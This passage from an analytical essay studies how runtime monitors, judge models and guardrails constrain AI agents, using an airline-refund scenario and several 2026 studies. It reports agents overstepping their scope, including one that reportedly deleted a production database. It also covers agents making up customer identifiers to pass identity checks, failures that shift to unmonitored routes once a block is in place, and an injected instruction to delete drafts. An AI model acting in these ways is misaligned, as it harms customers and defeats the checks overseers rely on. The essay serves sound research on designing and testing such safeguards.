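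### Five ways to settle an open case

Each way of handling open cases gives somebody the power to write the missing rule, whether or not the airline intended it.

| Method | Who in effect becomes the author | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Allow by default | The agent's model | A harmful call that nobody foresaw goes through |
| Deny by default | Whoever listed the permitted calls | False block |
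| Ask a person | The person who answers, and whoever decides when to ask | Approval without a proper look |
| Ask a judge model | Whoever worded the rule, and the judge's developer | Verdicts that vary or ignore a missing fact |
| Rely on the agent's trained judgment | The model's developer | A plausible guess that nobody checks |

The choice of default also affects who will report a gap. Ayres and Gertner (1989) argued that courts should sometimes fill a gap with a term that one party dislikes, to give that party a reason to raise the matter in advance. Denial by default can work the same way. A tool provider whose calls the monitor keeps blocking will soon explain what they do, and a customer who can't get a refund can phone. If the monitor allows too much, the person harmed may not know. For example, customer 41 might not hear for months that customer 40 has taken the whole refund.

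Neither default helps with the shared booking, because a default applies only when no rule mentions a call, and here a rule covers refunds and returns a verdict. Software can easily detect a tool that isn't on the list, but to detect an unusual booking it needs a description of the usual kind. The airline could write each rule's assumptions into the rule, such as "this booking has exactly one owner", and send any booking that doesn't fit them to its staff.

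Asking a person works only if the right person reads the question and answers it. Customer 40 would approve a refund to herself, so the question has to go to an employee. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many approvals were careless. But people who approve requests without reading them leave the decision to the model.

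### A judge that reads plain-language rules

A judge model can apply a word like "reasonable" without anyone turning it into a formula. As of November 2026, Google has such a judge in preview, called semantic governance policies. According to Google Cloud's documentation, an administrator writes a rule in plain English, and the system evaluates it "as expressed" instead of translating it into a policy language. For each call the agent proposes, a language model reads the rules, the user's request, the conversation and the list of tools. The call runs only if the model finds that it matches the user's request and follows the company's rules. One sample rule bars automated refunds above $75, so the judge would reject a refund of $89.

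Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, describes Google's example of a finance agent with a single rule. Before the company publishes its quarterly results, the agent may send them only to company addresses, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". That wording rules out three excuses someone might try. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor.

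The agent then reads a document with hidden text telling it to delete some drafts. The company's rule is about emails, but the judge denies the deletion because the user didn't ask for it and no policy allows it. The check on the user's intent, which is on unless the company switches it off, therefore denies by default any action the user didn't request.

That check can't settle the shared booking, because customer 40 did ask for the whole refund. The judge must decide from the words "verified owner", and it can return only "allow" or "deny". It can't report that the rule doesn't cover a case, and it may decide the next such case differently. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google software engineer quoted by Pogorelec, warns that verdicts may vary and recommends a trial period before enforcement. Sehrawat also advises companies to put any fact that a rule depends on into the agent's instructions, since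 the judge receives only the conversation, the instructions and the policies. If none of these mentions that customer 41 paid half the fare, the judge can't take it into account.

When a judge model interprets a rule, the company that trained the model shares authorship of the rule with whoever worded it. A new version of the judge could change the rule's meaning even if nobody at the airline edits it. The ContrAgent experiments showed that a judge can also be far too strict.

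A similar service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets people write rules in natural language but enforces them deterministically. Someone therefore has to decide what "reasonable" means while drafting the rule, when a manager can still read the result and object.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and trained judgment

The airline can also leave open cases to the agent's model. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec has a few hard rules, which developers and users can't override, and a larger set of defaults, which they can. A default is the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. For actions with side effects, the Spec lists considerations for the model to weigh, such as avoiding irreversible steps and keeping actions proportionate to their purpose.

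OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version puts faithfulness to human intent first and drops most of the rules on style. OpenAI's reason, given in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

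In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the Spec warns that a model following instructions only literally will fail in the cases its users did not fully anticipate. It also warns against the opposite mistake, in which a model "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and replaces their judgment with its own. The model should instead point out consequences people have overlooked and ask when an instruction is unclear. The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) already told the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent. A model that followed this advice would notice the second owner and pass the request to the airline's staff.

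According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and trains the models, developers direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the work within both. The airline can therefore fill any gap it knows about. For the rest, the model falls back on its training, so OpenAI ends up writing a refund rule for an airline whose business it has never studied. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec also lets users override the section on side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change. An operator that wants a firm limit on side effects should therefore put it in the runtime contract.

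OpenAI argues against leaving everything to judgment. Greater intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but it doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. OpenAI also expects ambiguity to cause more problems as models act more independently, and it admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

### What coding agents did when limits were missing

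Ji and colleagues tested agents' judgment on DevOps tasks, which involve building, releasing and running software. A typical task is to delete an old branch of code or roll back a faulty release. They describe a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS in which an agent reportedly deleted the production database and its backups while working on a test environment. The instruction had not confined the agent to the test environment.

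The benchmark has 69 tasks, each with 32 versions of the instruction. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action and how exactly they identify the target (four levels each), and in how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). The environment and the correct action stay the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the wording. The agents ran without asking for permission. A program then compared the system's state with the one outcome the researchers had defined as safe.

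In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, it changed the wrong object or went further than necessary, depending on the combination of agent software and model. Across all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%.

Vague targets reduced safe outcomes the most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted ended safely. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one" when several objects fit that description, only 8.6% did. The test's design partly explains this drop, because an agent that guesses among several candidates will often guess wrong. The more revealing result is that agents still acted in about 60% of the runs with the vaguest targets, compared with 71% when the target was exact.

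The extent of the possible damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained, and in 64.0% when it would have affected shared or production systems.

How often an agent asked a question depended on the model and the software around it. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini, an OpenAI model, asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's software but in 10.5% in another program, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's software makes asking easier, perhaps through a dedicated tool. Agents asked more as the target became vaguer, probably because "which of these branches?" is easy to ask. They didn't consistently ask more when the purpose was unclear or the stakes were higher.

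These were not the strongest models of 2026, and newer ones may be more careful. Some violations may also have been defensible choices, since the researchers accepted only one outcome per task. One set of published figures is inconsistent. Every run either succeeded safely, overstepped or had no recorded effect, so the three shares should add up to 100%, but they add up to between 115% and 121% for each combination. The reported rates of action agree with the first two shares, so the mistake is probably in the share of runs with no recorded effect.

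Other studies suggest that agents can learn to ask at better moments. Vijayvargiya et al. (2026) found in *Ambig-SWE* that models had trouble telling complete programming instructions from incomplete ones, but performed up to 74% better on the incomplete ones when they interacted with the user. *Ask or Assume* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that saved its questions for more complex tasks and did about as well as agents with full instructions.

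Agents also exceeded their scope more often on tasks that involved shared infrastructure, such as deployment or traffic routing. Ji and colleagues found rates of 59.8% and 77.2% in the two groups of such tasks, and 14.4% to 37.6% in the seven other groups, where the task usually affected a single object. At the airline, a refund affects one booking, while a change to the fare table affects every customer, so requiring the agent to ask an employee makes more sense for the fare change.

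The answer to such a question can become a rule. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution, which needs rulings on cases its writers couldn't anticipate, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls it a living document that changes as OpenAI finds new cases to specify. The airline's staff might decide that each owner of a shared booking gets back what they paid, and a developer could then add this to the contract. But the staff have to learn of the case first, and they won't if an agent or a judge settles it without telling anyone. Google's judge records its verdicts and reasons in a log, where a company can look for cases its rules don't cover.

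## Where failures appear once a contract is enforced

A log of verdicts shows only whether the agent met the conditions that somebody wrote. Once the airline blocks one kind of mistake, its agent may start making another kind that no condition covers. If this happened often, the agent could conform to its contract 100% of the time and still send money to the wrong people nearly as often as before.

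The claim has three premises:

1. The contract forbids some harmful ways of finishing a task and omits others.
2. After a block, the agent keeps trying to finish the task.
3. It then takes an omitted harmful way more often than it would have without the block.

Almost every contract is incomplete, so the first premise is easy to accept. The other two are about the agent, and they need evidence.

### Measured and unmeasured work

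The economic version of the argument comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. A worker puts effort t₁ into a task the employer can measure and t₂ into one it can't, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer pays α for each unit of measured work. The worker also does some unmeasured work without extra pay, because work is pleasant up to a point, and stops when more of it would become a burden. The worker's choice therefore satisfies

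C₁ = α and C₂ = 0

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of a little more effort on each task. If higher pay raises t₁, then t₂ must also change to keep C₂ at zero:

dt₂/dt₁ = −C₁₂/C₂₂

C₂₂ is positive because each extra hour is harder than the last. C₁₂ measures how work on one task changes the cost of more work on the other. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and paying for measured work reduces unmeasured work. If one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and paying for measured work increases both. So under this theory, pressure on one task doesn't always harm the others.

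Enforcing a rule on one of an agent's tasks can help or hurt its performance on others. A rule that makes the agent look up a booking before issuing a refund also gives it the correct price, which should make the refund amount more accurate. A rule that requires a confirmation at every step may use up the conversation's turn limit before the agent can do other checks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis covers blocking a call as well as paying for good behaviour. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by restricting the activities that compete with it, and they expect more restrictions where the employer can't measure the work it wants. When a monitor blocks a shortcut, every remaining route, safe or unsafe, becomes relatively more attractive, and which one the agent takes depends on how it chooses among them.

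### Three ways to finish a refund

Suppose the airline's agent can finish a refund in three ways. It can skip the identity check, which works in 90% of cases. It can make up an identifier that the system accepts, which works in 80%. Or it can ask the customer for the details, which works in 60%, because some customers have forgotten their security code or refuse to give it. The contract requires a successful identity check before any refund, so it forbids only the first.

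| Agent | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the likeliest route | Skips the check: 90% completed, all unsafe | Makes up an identifier: 80% completed, all unsafe |
| Takes the likeliest route, but asks the customer when blocked | Skips the check: 90% completed, all unsafe | Asks: 60% completed, all safe |

Both agents score 100% for conformance under the contract. The one that makes up identifiers also completes more tasks, so an airline comparing them on conformance and completion would choose the wrong one.

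Even the worse agent now makes fewer unsafe refunds, 80 per 100 requests instead of 90. The contract does more harm than good only if a refund with a made-up identifier is more than 1.125 times (90/80) as harmful as one with no check. That is possible, because an agent that skips the check usually pays the real owner, while one that makes up an identifier may open a stranger's account.

Displacement can occur under a contract that is working well, even if the agent doesn't plan a way around the rule. Suppose a model skips the check in 50% of runs, makes up an identifier in 10% and asks in 40%. If a block removes the first option and leaves the odds between the other two unchanged, the model will make up identifiers in 20% of runs and ask in 80%. The rate of made-up identifiers doubles, but the total rate of unsafe attempts falls from 60% to 20%.

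An agent doesn't show displacement if it stops or asks for help after a block, or if it was already making up identifiers just as often before the block.

### Where to look for failures

The airline would find little of this in its monitor's log:

| Place | Example at the airline | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unmentioned action | The agent can't pay a refund, so it issues a travel voucher for the same amount | No violation |
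| Arguments and data | The agent passes the identity check with a made-up customer number | A successful check |
| Evidence that a predicate reads | The agent records the customer's consent before the customer has replied | Consent given |
| Free text | The agent tells the customer that the money is on its way | No violation |
| Unfinished task | The agent apologises and ends the conversation | A blocked call |
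| False block | The owner can't get a refund after a failed payment | A blocked call |
| Drafting | After complaints, a developer deletes the condition on ownership | No violation, even when strangers are paid |

The failures in the first four rows can be displacement if blocking made them more common. An unfinished task or a false block leaves the customer worse off, but the agent has done nothing unsafe. In the last row, people respond to enforcement by weakening the contract, so the failure is now in the text of the rule instead of the agent's behaviour.

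A false block can also lead to an unsafe act in a conversation that would otherwise have gone well. For example, if a contract wrongly blocks 50 of 1,000 proper refunds and the agent responds to a fifth of those blocks by making something up, the contract has caused ten violations.

### The Verifier Tax study

The main evidence cited for displacement comes from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran 2,970 simulated conversations on the 50 airline and 115 retail tasks of *τ-bench*. The agents used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI and GLM-4-9B. Each model ran every task three times in each of three designs:

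- In the baseline, the model calls tools directly, with the policy in its prompt.
- In the second design, the model first plans, then proposes an action, and then reviews the proposal as a verifier using general instructions.
- The third design adds the policy's rules to the verifier's prompt.

One model plays all the roles in a run. If the verifier rejects a proposal, the agent gets the reason and can try again. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal goes ahead anyway, but this happened in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier.

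A script then checked the finished runs for three kinds of violation: changing data before an identity check, acting without the customer's explicit confirmation, and using made-up or ungrounded data. A run is a success if its final data are correct, and the success is unsafe if the run contains a violation. The table gives safe and unsafe successes as percentages of all runs.

| Model and domain | No verifier: safe / unsafe | General verifier: safe / unsafe | Verifier with rules: safe / unsafe |
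|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0 / 22.7 | 0.7 / 24.7 | 0.0 / 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0 / 21.2 | 0.0 / 20.0 | 0.6 / 20.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7 / 28.0 | 5.3 / 20.7 | 4.7 / 20.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6 / 2.3 | 4.4 / 1.2 | 2.9 / 2.6 |

The safe success rate never exceeds 5.3%. Yet Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals in retail. The "tax" in the title refers to the extra planning and checking, which multiplied the number of tokens by 2.0 to 2.8.

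### Did the verifier cause the violations?

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues say the safe success rate (SSR) was low because "agents found other unsafe routes" after being blocked. They also list the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR", though with their lowest certainty rating. The study's own results don't support either statement.

Safe success was already between 0.0% and 2.6% without a verifier, and it didn't fall in any of the eight comparisons. The largest change was for GLM-4-9B, which rose from one safe success in 150 airline runs to eight with the general verifier, while its unsafe successes fell by about seven percentage points.

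Made-up identifiers were also common without a verifier. In retail, GPT-OSS-20B had violations involving ungrounded data in 93.7% of runs and the other two kinds in 0.0%. All the unsafe successes of the agent without a verifier, 21.2% of its runs, must therefore have involved ungrounded data. Sah and colleagues describe the 93.7% as a share of all runs in their table of violations but as a share of failures elsewhere, which doesn't affect the 21.2%. If the table is right, the agent without a verifier had such violations in at least 81% of its runs, even if every run with a verifier had one too, because the three designs had equal numbers of runs.

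The 0.0% is also a problem for the displacement reading. Without a verifier, GPT-OSS-20B never changed a retail customer's data before an identity check or without confirmation, so there were no such failures for a verifier to turn into made-up identifiers.

The study's main example of a made-up identifier also comes from an agent with no verifier. A customer wants to change a delivery address but hesitates to share personal information. The agent searches for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the simulated shop returns an account, and the agent completes the task. Nothing had blocked the agent, but the customer's reluctance had made the safe route harder, and that was apparently enough for it to invent the details.

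Sah and colleagues write mostly about agents that get stuck. They report that after nearly 85% of interventions, the agent found no safe alternative and looped or stalled. That would leave tasks unfinished, which is a different failure from finding another unsafe route.

Displacement may still have happened in some runs. GLM-4-9B skipped identity checks in 42.4% of airline runs and used ungrounded data in 68.9%, and a verifier could have turned these failures into the other kind. The published figures combine all three designs. The researchers have the logs to separate the figures by design, which would be a simple first test for displacement.

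### How both figures can be high

A verifier can stop 94% of bad proposals while 94% of runs still contain a violation, partly because the interception rate counts proposals and the violation rate counts runs. One missed proposal is enough to make a run unsafe. If an agent makes five bad proposals and the verifier catches each with a probability of 0.941, at least one gets through in 26% of runs.

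This can't be the whole explanation. To reach 93.7% this way, an agent would need about 45 bad proposals per run, but GPT-OSS-20B averaged only about 26 model calls in retail, including planning and checking calls.

The verifier's instructions require it to approve tools that search for customer data, because the agent needs those tools to find out who the customer is. A search for John Doe therefore passes, but the script that audits the finished run counts the made-up name as a violation. As a contract, the verifier's rules are too weak, because they require a confirmed identity before a change but don't require the identifying details to come from the customer. Sah and colleagues propose a check in code that traces every identifier to an earlier point in the conversation.

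The audit may also have been too strict. Its definition covers identifiers "not grounded in retrieved environment state". Read literally, that includes an email address that the customer typed, since no tool had retrieved it. One of the study's examples also suggests that the audit was too strict. GPT-OSS-20B, working with the rule-based verifier on an airline task, gets a user ID from the customer and looks up the booking. The verifier rejects an improper refund, and the agent explains the policy and transfers the customer to a human. The run earns full marks, and the researchers present it as a safe recovery. But their results show no safe successes for that model and design in airline tasks, and even one would have appeared as 0.7%. Either this run was not among those counted or the audit marked it as a violation.

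Other teams measured much higher rates of safe success for unguarded agents on closely related tasks. Kamath and colleagues found 11.3% in retail and 12.0% in airline for Qwen3-8B, a smaller model than GPT-OSS-20B, and He and colleagues found 28% to 52% in airline for four commercial models. The comparison is rough because each team used its own rules and prompts, but it suggests that this study's near-zero rate reflects its models, prompts and audit at least as much as any general property of agents.

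The verifier was also a prompted language model, while most of the monitors described so far are ordinary code. The study is evidence about small models checking themselves, and it can't show what happens when code reliably blocks one route.

### Agents that finish their tasks under enforcement

Enforcement in code raised the share of airline tasks completed within policy for Agent-C and Soteria, and it did not reduce task completion with the guardrails of Hong and colleagues. These results suggest that blocked agents did not usually turn to other harmful actions, because the benchmarks compare the final data with a correct answer and count a refund on the wrong booking as a failed task.

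That comparison catches only some displaced failures. An agent that makes up an identifier and happens to reach the right account leaves the same final data as one that asked for the identifier. The made-up identifier wouldn't show up in the conformance scores either, because they cover only the rules each team wrote.

Hong and colleagues report one result on a broader measure, the policy score from their in-car assistant's benchmark, which relies partly on a model as judge. The score rose from 0.83 to 0.97 with the guardrails, so agents were not breaking other parts of the policy more often. But code could enforce all but one of that policy's requirements, which left little room for failures to shift to unenforced ones. The airline policy would be a better test because it has more requirements that code can't enforce.

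Enforcing a contract can reduce how many tasks an agent completes. On file and document tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% without a guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria. But more than half of the completions without a guardrail involved a violation, and the share of tasks completed without one rose from 11.6% to 18.6% with Soteria.

### What false blocks cost

Strict checks can also stop a great deal of acceptable work. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this for agents that manage computer systems. Such an agent reads a record, plans a change and then writes it, and another program may alter the record in between. The researchers built 16 kinds of operation on a PostgreSQL database and compared three guards that run at the moment of writing:

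- The epoch guard blocks the write if anything in the system has changed.
- The version guard blocks it if that record has changed.
- The predicate guard checks the operation's safety conditions again and blocks the write only if one is now false.

Suppose the airline's agent is about to refund booking R481 when another program updates the booking's meal preference. The version guard would stop the refund, but the predicate guard would check the owner and the payment record and let it through.

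In 1,600 scripted cases with a harmless change, the epoch guard blocked every write, the version guard blocked 80%, and the predicate guard blocked none. All three prevented every unsafe write that the declared conditions covered. Without a guard, writes were unsafe in 45.5% of all 3,520 scripted cases. In a busier test, 16 programs changed records at once, and 70% of their changes were harmless. Agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the predicate guard, 33.5% with the version guard, and 3.5% with the epoch guard.

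However, the predicate guard catches only the dangers its author wrote conditions for. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that the declared conditions did not mention, such as an approval that expires just before the agent grants someone access. The predicate guard let all five through in every trial. The other two guards stopped the three that changed the record itself, although nobody had written a rule about them. In the airline example, a new fraud warning on a booking would be such a change. A crude check can therefore protect against a case the author forgot, but it also blocks many actions it should allow. It makes more sense for rare and irreversible actions than for everyday refunds.

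Even a simple check can fail if the agent supplies the evidence for it. In one variant, the version guard used the version number that the model wrote in its proposal. The small models sometimes wrote a wrong number, which occasionally matched the record's new version, and 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write. When the software recorded the number as the agent read the record, there were no unsafe writes.

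Zheng and colleagues also examined what agents do after a correct block. In 1,839 cases where no retry was safe, they varied the message that four small models received:

| Message after the block | Agent tries the unsafe write again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A precondition failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
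| Which condition failed and the value found | 1.6% |

The guard would block these retries too, so they are not displaced failures, but they bear on the second premise of the displacement argument. Whoever writes the message can change whether an agent persists after a block, so persistence is not a fixed trait of the model. Hong and colleagues likewise attribute the good results of their guardrails to error messages that identify the requirement the agent broke. The experiment does not show whether an agent that gives up on the blocked write looks for another unsafe way to reach the same goal.

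### An experiment to isolate displacement

To measure displacement, researchers need to compare what the same agent does next when a call is blocked and when it goes ahead. They could let an agent run until it first proposes a forbidden call, such as a refund with no identity check, and save the conversation and the database at that point. They would then continue from the saved state twice, once with the call allowed and once with a code-based monitor blocking it. Displacement is the difference

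D = P(omitted violation | blocked) − P(omitted violation | allowed)

where an omitted violation is one that the contract doesn't mention and that occurs after the saved point. If D is positive, the block has caused new failures. Every run in which the call went ahead contains at least one violation, the forbidden call itself. The share of blocked runs with no violation at all therefore measures the benefit of the block, which the researchers can weigh against D.

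People who did not write the contract should draw up the list of violations before the runs begin, and the list has to be broader than the contract. Reviewers should not see the block messages in the transcripts they label, so that they don't know which runs had a block. They should also separate made-up identifiers from details the customer supplied, which the audit in *The Verifier Tax* may not have done.

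More versions of the test could separate the possible causes. A second contract could also require every identifier to come from the customer or an earlier tool result, to show whether failures move again or the agent starts asking for identifiers. Varying the message would show how much its explanation matters. Blocking some acceptable calls on purpose would show how often false blocks lead to unsafe workarounds. Some tasks should involve a customer who has forgotten the security code, so that the only right outcome is to hand the case to a person.

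The experiment would need about 430 separate runs in each group to detect a rise in omitted violations from 5% to 10% at the usual statistical standards, counting only runs in which the agent proposed a forbidden call. By comparison, Sah and colleagues mention just three safety rejections for GPT-OSS-20B in retail. The agent must also complete a fair share of tasks safely when nothing blocks it, because otherwise a failure after a block may only mean that the task was too hard.
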